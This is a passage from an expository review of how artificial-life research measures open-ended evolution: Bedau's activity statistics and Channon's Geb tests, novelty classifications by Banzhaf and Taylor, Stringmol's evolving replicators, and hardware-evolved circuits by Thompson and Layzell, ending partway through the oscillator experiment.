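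Bedau and colleagues varied Echo's mutation rate, the probability of interaction, and a tax that agents pay to stay alive. With almost no mutation, only one genotype existed at a time. Its activity rose by one at every step, as did that of the single genotype in the shadow, so the difference was zero. With mutation at nearly every position, almost every child had a new genotype, and no genotype lasted. Both extremes fall in class 1. Moderate mutation, frequent interaction and a fairly high tax put Echo in class 2, with new activity well above the shadow's in a typical run of five million steps. Diversity stayed bounded under all the settings, so Echo never reached class 3, which contained only the fossil record.

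Bedau and colleagues think the difference lies in niches, the ways of life open to an organism. In the biosphere, new organisms create niches for others, whereas the models have a fixed set of possibilities. They doubt that larger or longer simulations would help. But they note that the fossil curve resembles the early part of the Bugs curve, before the population ran out of improvements, so the biosphere's evolutionary activity might also level off, on a much longer timescale.

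The fossil result has two further weaknesses. First, rocks from recent periods are better sampled, which makes diversity appear to rise towards the present, and the growth in total activity since the Permian comes mainly from rising diversity. Second, the biosphere has no neutral shadow. Bedau and colleagues argue that it does not need one, because a badly adapted family would probably have died out before leaving fossils. Even so, the comparison corrects the simulations for chance but not the fossil data.

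### Geb passes the test

Alastair Channon's Geb was, by his account, the first autonomous artificial system to show class 3 behaviour. Its world is a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each with room for one agent. A neural network controls each agent and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The agent can try to mate with the agent in front of it, kill that agent, turn left or right, or move forward. Channon wrote no fitness function, and agents die only when others kill them or a newborn takes their square. A behaviour's success therefore depends entirely on what the other agents do.

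The genotype is a string of bits, initially a single 0. When two agents mate, the program joins part of one string to part of the other, with the cut shifted by one position so that strings can lengthen, and then flips one bit. The program reads the string as a set of growth rules. Each rule matches certain neurons by their labels, replaces them with up to two others, and specifies the links between them. The network grows by these rules during the agent's life, from three neurons to a maximum of 20.

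In every run, the first dominant species turned in circles while trying to kill and reproduce, and its members kept one another moving by supplying input to one another's networks. "Rebels" then evolved that could detect the signals passing between the circling agents, turn to face those agents, and attack them. Later species were clearly different, but Channon could not work out what they were doing, which was partly why he turned to the activity statistics.

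*Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) reported 20 runs. Channon used growth rules as components and counted only those used in an agent's development. The typical run lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million births. Total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive. Diversity was bounded, as he had expected, because the program limits the number of agents and neurons.

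This pattern is missing from the original table, where class 3 requires unbounded diversity. Bedau and colleagues noted in a footnote that total activity would also be unbounded if the mean grew without limit, but they had never seen this happen. Channon added the pattern to class 3. Three of his 20 runs did not show it. In two, the population nearly died out, and in the third, a mutation led the only surviving species to stop reproducing.

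### A shadow that does not drift

Channon then questioned the test that Geb had just passed. He was most concerned about the shadow. After millions of births under random selection, its growth rules no longer resemble those of the real population, so it is a poor guide to how the real rules would fare by chance. He also objected to using the mean, because when diversity is bounded, a single component that never dies out makes the mean grow for ever, as genotype X would in the example above. The median is a better guide to typical components, but in Geb it appeared bounded once he had corrected for the shadow. Because the shadow was unreliable, he trusted neither this result nor the favourable ones, and in 2001 he called the question unresolved.

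*Improving and still passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2003) introduced a corrected version, and *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) described it in full. Every 1,000 steps, the program records which components are present and then resets the shadow to match the real population. A component gains a point if it has survived in the real run but not in the shadow, loses a point if it has survived only in the shadow, and gains nothing if it has survived in both. If genotype X had also survived in the shadow at each of its six steps, its corrected activity would be 0 instead of 6.

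The corrected scores also give a simple threshold for adaptation. A component that does not affect survival is as likely to lose points as to gain them, so the lowest scores indicate how far luck can move a component's score in either direction. No score in the 20 new runs fell as low as −30, so Channon counted a component as adaptive once it reached +30, and as new only at that moment.

Total, mean and median activity all kept rising in a typical Geb run of more than eight million steps, and new activity stayed positive. Five of the 20 runs failed to show this, three because the population nearly died out and two because the only species stopped reproducing. Channon attributed these failures to the small population, which never exceeds 400. He concluded that there was "reason to believe" that Geb's evolution is unbounded, but wanted the test applied to more systems.

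The strongest support for the revised test comes from Stout and Spector (2005), who tried to defeat it by reaching class 3 with systems that nobody would consider lifelike. Channon reports that they used populations that changed by chance alone, others with a fixed fitness function, and others whose fitness function changed at regular intervals. None reached class 3. Their results suggest a trade-off in systems with simple fitness functions. Under a fixed function, useful innovations run out, and when the function changes, earlier adaptations lose their value. To pass, a system must keep needing new adaptations while the old ones stay useful.

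### The five-step procedure

Channon's 2024 procedure combines these methods with two further analyses. The experimenter calculates the basic statistics, corrects each component's activity with a resetting shadow, and classifies the long-term trends. If the result is class 3, the experimenter tests whether diversity and complexity increase with system size, and then measures how fast.

Larger versions matter because any real system has limited room. If diversity stops rising, the experimenter can enlarge the world or the population and check whether diversity then reaches a higher level. Channon calls a system indefinitely scalable when repeated enlargements keep raising diversity and nobody has found a limit.

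According to Channon, only the biosphere, Geb and an ecosystem simulation by Pichler have shown unbounded total activity before any correction for chance. Geb is the only artificial system to have passed the classification with corrected activity. It is also the only one that anyone has tested for scalability, and it passed, but its complexity grows only logarithmically. Channon measured complexity by the number of different growth rules used to build one agent, which he compares to genes. Extrapolating from his results, he estimated that a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents, each with up to 160 million neurons, would raise the maximum to about 53 rules, whereas a nematode worm has about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

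In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (March 2026), de Pinho and Sinapayen applied the first three steps to the Tree of Life Simulation, which Sinapayen wrote. The program continually places random agents in the centre of a 50-by-50 grid. Agents move, clone themselves, and eat other agents that their sensors can detect. Each inherits traits such as speed, maximum energy and the age at which it can reproduce. De Pinho and Sinapayen treated every value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a separate gene, and used these genes as components.

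They ran the program 20 times, for two million steps each, and judged the trends by eye. Before correction, total activity looked unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in the other eight. After correction with a resetting shadow, total and median activity were bounded in all 20 runs and even fell below zero, while new activity was mostly zero. None of the runs passed the third step, so the growth in the eight runs that had looked unbounded is not evidence of continuing adaptation.

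De Pinho and Sinapayen point out that the simulation might still pass if they counted individuals or species instead of genes. Counting genes also makes reinvention look the same as survival, because in the activity formula a value that disappears and later returns by a fresh mutation resumes its old count. This could easily happen with traits that are single numbers.

### MODES and other measures

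Instead of a single test, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), propose separate estimates of a system's potential for change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity. Separating these is useful because a population that keeps alternating between two old forms changes without producing anything new. To avoid writing a neutral shadow for every system, Dolson and colleagues use a filter that keeps only components whose descendants persist for a substantial number of generations. Channon objects that persistence alone does not show adaptation, so he subtracts the persistence that occurs under random selection. This is a good objection to using the filter as a test of adaptation, but it doesn't affect the case for measuring several properties. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found only a loose connection between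 the three properties in its title, so a researcher could not have inferred the others by measuring one.

Other researchers have changed what increases the activity count. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of moving patterns in a continuous cellular automaton, uses a measure by Droop and Hickinbotham in which a component's activity increases only when its share of the population rises, so a component that stays common without spreading adds nothing. This measure doesn't reward stagnation, but it also ignores the continued usefulness of old adaptations, which Bedau and Packard wanted to include.

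*Genesis* (2026) distinguishes continuing activity from open-endedness. It classifies a run as "sustained" if the median share of genetic changes that last more than 500 generations is at least a tenth. To count as open-ended, a run must also show rising complexity in the organisms' expressed traits, measured by how hard they are to compress. As of July 2026, *Genesis* reported that no experiment had met this stricter standard.

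### What the designer has to choose beforehand

The activity statistics require much less foresight than a test for a particular ability, because the designer has to describe only the general type of component in advance, not the individual components. In Avida, Lenski and colleagues had to define EQU before they could reward programs for computing it. In Geb, Channon only had to specify what a growth rule is. The program opens a counter for each new rule, including rules that he never imagined and whose effects he cannot explain.

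As Packard and colleagues warned, this leaves out new things of any other type. If an experimenter counted genotypes in Tierra, a parasite would have the same kind of counter as a slightly altered ancestor. The statistics could show that the parasite lasted, but not that it lived in a new way. A group of programs that reproduced only by cooperating would have no counter of its own. Bedau and colleagues recognised this limitation in 1998 and called it the "emergence" problem.

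They also argued that it may matter little in practice, because a major innovation at one level usually affects others. For instance, a biologist counting cell types would see a burst of activity when multicellular life began. They inferred that Echo was probably not producing higher-level innovations, since its statistics showed no such burst. This argument is reasonable for innovations that depend on many new components, but weaker for those that arise when existing components combine differently. Even after a clear burst, someone would have to examine the organisms to find out what had appeared, and perhaps add a new type of component to the count.

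Palaeontologists routinely name families after finding the fossils, but designers of artificial systems usually choose components before the run, or at least before the final analysis. Channon first counted complete growth rules, but found that they often changed in ways that made no difference to the agent. Each such change replaced one component with another and interrupted the count, so he left out the most changeable parts. That choice relied on his knowledge of how Geb's networks develop. Bedau and colleagues accept that one system can belong to different classes at different levels, so a result of "unbounded" applies only to the type of component counted.

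Before Geb, researchers already disagreed about whether a system that passes the test is open-ended in any richer sense. Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999) presented simple models that he believed had reached unbounded activity. He described their success as "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measured. Channon replied that the models had not passed. One showed less new activity than its shadow, another had a lower mean than its shadow, and Maley had examined both only during their initial growth. This answers Maley's examples but not his general point. Geb gives that point some support, because it passes a stricter version of the test, yet nobody can identify the new behaviours that its statistics are supposed to reflect.

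Channon regards this as a serious weakness of Geb, and has called for systems that pass the test and also evolve behaviour that people can see. For his procedure, he defines an "interesting new kind" as any entity that has a new component above the threshold for adaptation. By this definition, Geb continually produces interesting new kinds. But a rule that makes an agent turn slightly faster would qualify just as well as one that introduces a new form of cooperation. The measure is therefore good evidence of continuing adaptation, but much weaker evidence of qualitative novelty.

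One response is to use general statistics first and then design measures for the particular system. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, describe how Stepney and Hickinbotham did this for Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which molecules and parasites evolve against each other. The researchers used general measures of activity to find where something was happening, then wrote specific ones to analyse some of the innovations. With this approach, the designer must describe a new kind of behaviour after it has appeared, and may have to do so repeatedly. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) argues that an open-ended system will eventually move outside any model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model.

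Knowing a system's design can be enough to predict a long-term trend in these statistics, though not which components will make it up. In 1997, Bedau and colleagues predicted that Echo would lack the biosphere's long-term growth in activity, and their own tests confirmed this a year later. They needed only to judge that Echo's agents would not keep creating new ways to live, without foreseeing any of its genotypes. Channon likewise expected Geb's diversity to be bounded because he knew the limits on its agents and neurons.

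## Novelty defined against the designer's model

An activity count can show that a component has lasted, but not whether it differs from earlier ones in degree or in kind. To judge this, Banzhaf and colleagues ask how much people must change their existing description of the system to account for each new thing.

### Scientific models, engineering models and meta-models

A scientific model describes something that already exists, while an engineering model specifies something that people intend to build. If a biologist's model of a cell does not match the cell, the biologist corrects the model. If a finished bridge sags where the drawings show it level, the engineer repairs the bridge.

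A simulation of evolution has both an engineering model and a scientific model. The engineering model is the designer's specification of what the code should do, and the scientific model is an observer's description of what the program does when it runs. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère drew a similar distinction between the languages of design and observation, but unlike Banzhaf and colleagues, they also required the observer to be surprised.

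To test whether simple rules can produce a higher-level behaviour, a researcher has to keep that behaviour out of the engineering model, because if it is built in, its appearance shows only that the code works.

A meta-model is the set of concepts that people use to build a model. A model of the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions by which cells release energy, uses the concepts "reaction", "metabolite" and "enzyme", and models of other metabolic pathways can use the same three. The choice of concepts limits what a model can represent. A model of a pathway that uses equations for concentrations leaves out where the molecules are and how chance affects them. A model made of individual agents and rules can include both.

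Banzhaf and colleagues propose a meta-model for open-ended systems that consists mainly of entities, environments, interactions and levels. A level-0 entity has no internal structure in the model. Higher-level entities consist of lower-level ones that have organised into a stable whole. For example, if bacteria are at one level, cells with a nucleus, which have parts descended from bacteria, can be at the next, and animals and plants at the level above that.

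### Three types of novelty

Banzhaf and colleagues call their three types of novelty variation, innovation and emergence. Taylor, in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2019), renamed them because other researchers already used "innovation" and "emergence" in many different senses. His names are clearer:

- Exploratory novelty fits the current model. For example, a finch's beak grows longer, or a simulated creature has limbs of a length that nobody has seen before.
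- Expansive novelty changes the model but needs no new concepts. For example, a new species joins an ecosystem, or simulated creatures that used to move like snakes evolve legs.
- Transformational novelty requires a new concept in the meta-model. For example, creatures that could only move on the ground begin to fly, or single cells join to form a body.

Taylor calls such cases "potential" examples because the type of novelty depends on the model. Legs are merely expansive if the meta-model contains the concept of moving forward on land. Flight would also be expansive if the meta-model contained the broader concept of moving through any medium.

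Banzhaf and colleagues don't count exploratory novelty towards open-endedness because it occurs in anything that changes, such as a moving car. They call a system open-ended if it can continually produce expansive or transformational novelty. A genetic algorithm that evolves fixed-length bit strings doesn't meet this definition, however ingenious its solutions are. Genetic programming, which evolves programs that can grow, regularly produces expansive novelty, but an unchanging fitness function usually limits how much.

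Experimenters can combine this classification with the activity statistics. If they first sorted components by type, they could measure whether expansive novelty continues separately from exploratory novelty.

### A fixed program and a growing description

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, which all update at the same time. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies. All other cells stay as they are.

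Banzhaf and colleagues start with a scientific model that contains only the cells, at level 0, and the grid they sit in. When the program runs, cells switch between alive and dead. This is exploratory novelty, because the model already includes both states.

An observer soon notices small patterns of cells that repeat. In a row of three live cells, the middle one has two live neighbours and survives, while the two at the ends have one each and die. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three live neighbours and come alive. The row becomes a column, and the next update turns it back into a row. To describe this pattern as a single object, an oscillator, the observer has to add level 1 to the meta-model, which makes the oscillator a transformational novelty.

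The observer also notices gliders, patterns of five live cells that regain their shape every four updates, one cell further along a diagonal. Gliders also belong to level 1, which the observer's model now includes, so they add only a new type of entity to the model. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore class them as expansive. They also class collisions between gliders as expansive, because these add a new type of interaction, which can produce oscillators, more gliders and other patterns.

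Finally, the observer discovers that gliders and oscillators can together form a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Its parts are level-1 entities, so the machine requires level 2, and the novelty is again transformational.

The program never changed. Its rules allowed the Turing machine from the start and still refer only to cells and their neighbours. The observer's model, however, has gained two levels and several types of entity. An outcome can therefore be qualitatively new in this sense even though the rules always allowed it.

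However, the labels depend on the order of discovery. An observer who noticed a glider first would need to add level 1 for the glider, and the oscillator would then be merely expansive. Also, the Turing machine works only if its parts are in the right positions, and in practice a person puts them there, so it is better evidence of what the rules allow than of novelty the Game of Life produces on its own.

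### Taylor's two changes

Taylor keeps the three types but compares each novelty with the initial model, which people applied to the system when it started. Banzhaf and colleagues instead use the current model, which people update after every discovery. Unlike them, Taylor also counts the continual production of exploratory novelty as a form of open-endedness, provided that it is adaptive.

Both changes matter when a major transition happens more than once. Suppose a simulation begins with single cells, and three lineages independently evolve multicellular bodies. The second evolves a different kind of body from the first, and the third evolves a kind that the observers have already added to their model.

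| Transition | Judged by the current model | Judged by the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| First multicellular body | transformational | transformational |
| Second lineage, a new kind of body | expansive | transformational |
| Third lineage, a kind already in the model | exploratory | transformational |

All three transitions receive the same label when the initial model is the reference. Taylor's reason is that such a transition opens up new possibilities every time it occurs. The second multicellular lineage can evolve in ways that its single-celled ancestors could not, even though the observers already know what a multicellular body is.

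Under the rules of Banzhaf and colleagues, a system that produced only familiar kinds of body after the third transition would no longer be open-ended. If exploratory novelty counts, the system can still qualify, even when judged by the current model, as long as new adaptations keep appearing in those bodies. Taylor argues that a fixed set of possibilities may be too large for evolution to reach all the adaptive ones within the lifetime of the universe.

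Taylor slightly overstates his disagreement with Banzhaf and colleagues. He reads them as denying that any major transition after the first is transformational, but they deny this only for transitions to a level that the meta-model already contains. If the multicellular organisms formed colonies that acted as individuals, the observers would have to add another level, and the transition would again be transformational.

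The choice of reference model also affects whether designers can learn from one case without changing how they classify the next. If they judge novelty against the initial model, they can learn about multicellular bodies from the first lineage, write code to detect them, and still count the next case as transformational. If they judge it against their current model, the next case counts as less novel because they have already learned from the first.

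### Shortcuts

Ideally, the designer of a simulation would write only the level-0 rules, and all the higher levels would arise from them. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of levels. If every entity consists of m entities from the level below, one entity at level k contains m^k level-0 entities. With m = 100, one level-3 entity contains a million level-0 entities, and a population of a thousand contains a billion.

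Higher levels also tend to change more slowly, so the runs have to be longer. A small population at the top level weakens selection there and gives chance a larger role. Banzhaf and colleagues conjecture that any finite system made of discrete parts eventually reaches a limit that it can pass only if someone enlarges the system from outside.

Designers therefore use shortcuts. A shortcut is a higher-level property, such as individuality or fitness, that the designer writes into the code instead of letting it arise. In 2016, Banzhaf and colleagues knew of no artificial-life simulator without shortcuts. Stepney and Beslon (2016) observe that designers usually leave their shortcuts implicit, which makes it harder to see what the shortcuts prevent.

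*Individuality.* If the code defines what an individual is, each organism exists as a complete unit from the beginning. Nobody can observe individuals forming from loose parts at that level, though existing individuals may still combine into something larger. A weaker version fixes only the boundary around a group of parts and lets the parts determine the group's behaviour, so new kinds of individual can still appear at the same level.

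Tierra has something close to the weaker version, because the system sets the boundaries of each program but not what the program does. Those boundaries also don't fully separate the programs, since the parasites could run code belonging to their hosts.

If a simulation uses an outside routine to copy individuals, nobody can use it to study how replication began. Sterility is also impossible, because the routine copies any selected individual regardless of what that individual can do. In Tierra, by contrast, a mutation can leave a program unable to copy itself, and such programs can influence how the rest evolve. Designers who use an outside routine normally fix the types of mutation too. In some forms of genetic programming, however, individuals produce their own offspring, so the mechanism of variation can evolve.

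An explicit fitness function replaces the differences in reproduction that would otherwise result from how organisms live and interact. Many researchers think that this rules out open-ended evolution. Banzhaf and colleagues think open-ended evolution is still possible if the rest of the population can affect an individual's score. If organisms share a resource, for example, the same phenotype may do well among some neighbours and badly among others, so selection changes as the population evolves. They also warn that some designers who claim to have removed the fitness function have only renamed the score "energy".

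Shortcuts can also keep a simulated population alive. In Coreworld, a predecessor of Tierra, programs could overwrite one another, and they usually soon lost the ability to copy themselves. Ray prevented this in Tierra by protecting each program's memory. But then a single lineage could have filled the memory and stopped all reproduction, so he also needed the reaper.

By this classification, Tierra's results are more modest than Ray's surprise suggests. Ray started each run with a program that could copy itself, so lineages of similar programs were part of the model from the start. Parasites were a new kind of lineage, which makes them expansive novelty, but expansive novelty among the lineages eventually stopped. Banzhaf and colleagues find no transformational novelty in Tierra or Avida.

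They do find a possible case in Amoeba, a related system that starts without any self-copying program. When self-copying appears, the observer has to add lineages to the meta-model as a new level. Yet Amoeba's designer built the system with this possibility in mind. The relevant model therefore describes only what the system contains at the time, not what the designer hopes will appear later. By the same reasoning, the first self-copying programs in the soups of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues would count as transformational, although the researchers were looking for them.

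This differs from Ray's requirement that the creator should not have preconceived the result. Banzhaf and colleagues recommend a design method called CoSMoS, in which researchers include the properties they hope to see in a model of the subject they are studying, but leave them out of the model that guides the programming. They must also argue that their shortcuts neither prevent the hoped-for result nor build it in. Designers can therefore describe a new kind in advance, as long as they keep the description out of the rules that are supposed to produce it.

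### Five ways of capturing novelty

The program may need to contain a description for another purpose, which is to report a new kind when it appears or to treat it as a unit. Banzhaf and colleagues list five ways of dealing with a novelty once it occurs. They illustrate some of them with simulated birds, each of which steers by a few simple rules based on its neighbours. The example extends easily to all five:

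1. *Noticed outside the program.* Someone watches the birds on a screen, or analyses their recorded positions, and concludes that they have formed a flock. The code contains individual birds but no flocks.
2. *Anticipated and recognised.* Before the run, the designer writes a recogniser, which might report a flock whenever at least ten birds stay close together and fly in the same direction for 50 steps. The report has no effect on the birds.
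3. *Anticipated and captured.* The designer also writes code that turns the detected group into a component of the simulation. The flock now has its own position and speed, and other parts of the program can interact with it as a unit.
4. *Recognised by the running system.* Nobody has written a flock detector. The program examines its own activity, finds that certain groups of birds move as one, and writes new code to recognise such groups.
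5. *Captured by code the system writes.* The program also writes code that simulates the flock as a single object. This could save it from calculating every bird's movement separately.

Only the second and third ways require the designer to describe flocks in advance. A person who notices a flock on the screen can form the concept afterwards, and so can a researcher who analyses the recorded positions without looking for a particular pattern.

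When the program recognises flocks by itself, the designer needs no concept of a flock, but still has to supply a procedure for finding patterns. A procedure that looks for objects moving together would find flocks, and perhaps swarms or convoys, but it would miss a group of stationary birds that pass signals to one another. The designer has therefore still described in advance the kind of pattern the program can find, though in more general terms than "flock". How much this restricts the system depends on whether the procedure can also change.

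In 2016, this kind of self-recognition was largely an ambition. Banzhaf and colleagues listed it among the field's grand challenges and called for a simulation that could recognise new levels and write its own shortcuts to reach the next one. Such a simulation must produce new code as it runs, which programmers normally avoid because the code is hard to predict and debug.

*Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2020) reports all three types of novelty in Stringmol, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are short programs that act on one another. Because the programs can modify code, the system can exploit some of these novelties itself, while others are visible only to an outside observer.

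Exploiting a novelty doesn't require recognising it, however. Tierra's parasites used their hosts' copying procedures, and immune hosts stopped them, without any code that identified a program as a host or a parasite. A qualitatively new kind can therefore appear and affect later evolution even if nobody has anticipated it. The designer has to describe it in advance only when code written before the run must identify it.

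### Does the verdict depend on who chose the model?

An obvious objection to this account is that researchers can change how a novelty is classified by changing the model. With a poor initial model, almost everything counts as transformational. If the meta-model includes "any pattern of cells" as a concept, every object in the Game of Life is at most expansive.

Banzhaf and colleagues give examples of this dependence. If the last member of a species dies, the observer can set its population to zero, which is exploratory, or delete the species from the model, which is expansive. In a model of the atmosphere alone, a storm is only a large pattern in the air. But once it meets the legal definition of a hurricane, it would be an entity in a model of government, because it has a name and can trigger the release of reconstruction money. They also say they deliberately made each level a separate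 component of their meta-model so that every transition to a new level would be transformational, which is why the Turing machine is labelled transformational.

Even when researchers agree on a framework, they can be unsure whether a system is open-ended. Banzhaf and colleagues see clear open-ended dynamics, as they define the term, in Lenski's bacteria, some of which evolved the ability to feed on citrate that had always been in their growth medium. Yet in their closing discussion they say they know of no experiment that is genuinely open-ended in that sense. They also describe flocks in two ways, using them to illustrate the capture of emergent novelty but elsewhere calling them patterns that add no new level.

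They reply that novelty has no meaning without a model, since something is new only in comparison with what was there before. The model must represent the system well enough to be useful, but researchers who study different questions may reasonably choose different levels. Stepney (2021), in *Modelling and measuring open-endedness*, goes further and applies a simple model of open-endedness to open-endedness itself, which expands the concept and suggests that even its definition may need revision.

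The reply is convincing for questions about anticipation, which also depend on a particular person or piece of code. Asking whether a glider was described in advance makes sense only if one says by whom. The reply is less convincing for ranking systems, because a system with a sparse model will seem to produce more transformational novelty than one with a rich model. To compare them fairly, researchers would need to describe both with the same meta-model.

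Designers might also choose the model after seeing the results. Taylor's use of the initial model reduces this risk only if they write the model down before the run. Otherwise, they can reconstruct an initial model that leaves out whatever appeared.

### Can a fixed detector keep up?

Another objection is that if an open-ended system eventually produces things outside any model of it, recogniser code based on a particular model will eventually miss something. *What is a Parasite?* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2021) describes how this happened in Stringmol.

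When two Stringmol programs meet, they may bind where their sequences match. One program then runs and may copy its partner, change it or produce something else. The researchers started with a hand-written program that copied its partner, and initially classified every program as a replicator, a parasite or "other". A parasite was a program that others could copy but that could not copy them.

This classification stopped working as the programs evolved. Execution began to switch between the two partners, so nobody could locate the copying code in either one. Some programs made copies of themselves, using a partner only as a kind of catalyst. A program could also be a parasite on one partner and a replicator with another, so no single label fitted it.

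Stepney and Hickinbotham therefore moved the definitions from programs to the reactions between them. In the revised version, program R replicates program P if their reaction leaves more copies of P than there were before, regardless of which program contains the copying code. P is parasitic on R if R replicates P but P does not replicate R. Suppose R and P react and leave one R and two Ps, but when P's code runs first they leave one P, one R and a new program, A. Then P is parasitic on R. The roles may be reversed with a different partner, S, which is parasitic on P if P replicates S but S does not replicate P.

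The revised definition covers many mechanisms, including some the researchers describe as exotic, but it doesn't cover everything. Programs in this version of Stringmol occupy fixed positions on a grid and have no instruction for moving, but some reactions destroy a program and place a copy of it in a neighbouring cell, so the program in effect jumps. Because there is one copy before the reaction and one after it, a detector that looks for replication doesn't detect the jump. Stepney and Hickinbotham had to add a separate definition for "jumpers".

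They say that researchers can often write such definitions only after seeing an example, and that a truly open-ended system makes it impossible to define all the relevant properties beforehand. This follows partly from what they mean by open-ended, since no fixed list of detectors can be complete if the term implies that a system will go beyond every model of it. Whether Stringmol or any other system is open-ended in this sense remains an empirical question. In the Stringmol runs, one simple classification failed, and its replacement also needed additions.

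The same problem affects any test for a listed ability, including evaluations of AI systems, but researchers disagree about how serious it is for measuring open-endedness. In *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024), which Channon and colleagues summarise, Stepney and Hickinbotham defend using general measures first and then specific ones, as they did on Stringmol. López-Díaz and colleagues also want more attention to mechanisms, because classifying a system as open-ended does not explain how it became so.

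*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) explicitly rejects Stepney and Hickinbotham's doubts about measurement and maintains that quantifying open-endedness is possible and important. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a measure can detect something unfamiliar without identifying it. Activity statistics can do this within a chosen type of component, and a measure of how badly an observer predicts the system's next output needs no list of kinds. Neither would have identified jumping as the new behavior in Stepney and Hickinbotham's programs.

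## Evolved circuits and functions nobody listed in advance

Stringmol's jumping programs did not fit the researchers' definitions, but they consisted entirely of instructions the researchers had written. When evolution works on physical hardware, the result can also depend on effects nobody put into the design. In two well-known examples, researchers at the University of Sussex evolved one circuit to tell two tones apart and others to oscillate at a fixed frequency.

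### Telling two tones apart

Adrian Thompson ran the tone experiment in 1996 on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by changing the bits in the chip's memory. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), he describes using a 10-by-10 corner of its 4,096 cells. Each cell can perform a simple logical function and exchange signals with its four neighbours. The genotype was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, that set the cells' functions and connections, allowing about 10^542 configurations.

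The input was a square wave, a voltage that switches between high and low, at either 1 or 10 kilohertz (thousand cycles a second). The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. A cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so the circuit had to distinguish intervals about 100,000 times longer than its parts take to respond, which many people thought was impossible.

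Thompson started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The fitness function was

F = (1/10) · |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀|

where S₁ is the sum of the five readings for the 1 kHz tone and S₁₀ the sum for the 10 kHz tone. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal, and Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The formula rewards any difference in average output between the tones, in either direction, and contains nothing about how to produce it. In earlier experiments he had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those failed, and he stresses that the score has to reward very small improvements.

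The best circuit went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 strings came from parents that the program chose by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. The output of the best circuit changed as follows:

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 V | constant 5 V |
| 220 | roughly copies the input | roughly copies the input |
| 650 | high, with occasional low pulses | roughly copies the input |
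| 1,100 | almost steady 5 V | roughly copies the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high | mostly low |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |

The circuit from generation 1,100 solved half of the problem. Its output was a steady 5 volts for one tone and a copy of the input square wave for the other. The copy was high half the time, so it averaged about 2.5 volts, and the difference between the two average outputs was already half the maximum. By generation 2,800 the outputs for the two tones had swapped, which did not affect the score because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. The last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

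Thompson watched the output on an oscilloscope throughout, and wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells are logic gates, which are groups of amplifying transistors. Designers follow rules that keep the transistors fully on or fully off, so they can treat the circuit as pure logic. He imposed no such rules, and the evolving circuits used the whole range of voltages in between.

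### Cells connected to nothing

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no connection that could carry their output to the rest of the circuit, yet fixing them reduced performance, in one case severely. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

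How the circuit measures time is still not fully understood. While the input is high, the circuit shows no detectable activity, but within about 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, it responds according to how long the high pulse lasted. The most likely explanation involves parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of small amounts of charge in wires and transistors.

The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the population had experienced during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone became unsteady. When he cooled it to 23.5°C, the problem was with the 1 kHz tone instead. He also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness there, but another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect, and 100 more generations restored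 perfect performance. The original circuit also worked less well on a second chip of the same type.

### An oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. He built an "evolvable motherboard", on which about 1,500 electronic switches could connect the components in any combination. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiment, which used ten transistors and a target frequency of 25 kHz.

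A random network of transistors rarely oscillates, so when Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation, evolution had nothing to start from. He then also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if it was just noise. The fitness function added a reward for a steady frequency close to the target, but only above 60 Hz, a limit meant to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. The equipment sampled each circuit 20 times over 2 milliseconds.

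Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Like Thompson's circuit, they depended on their particular components. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A computer simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate.

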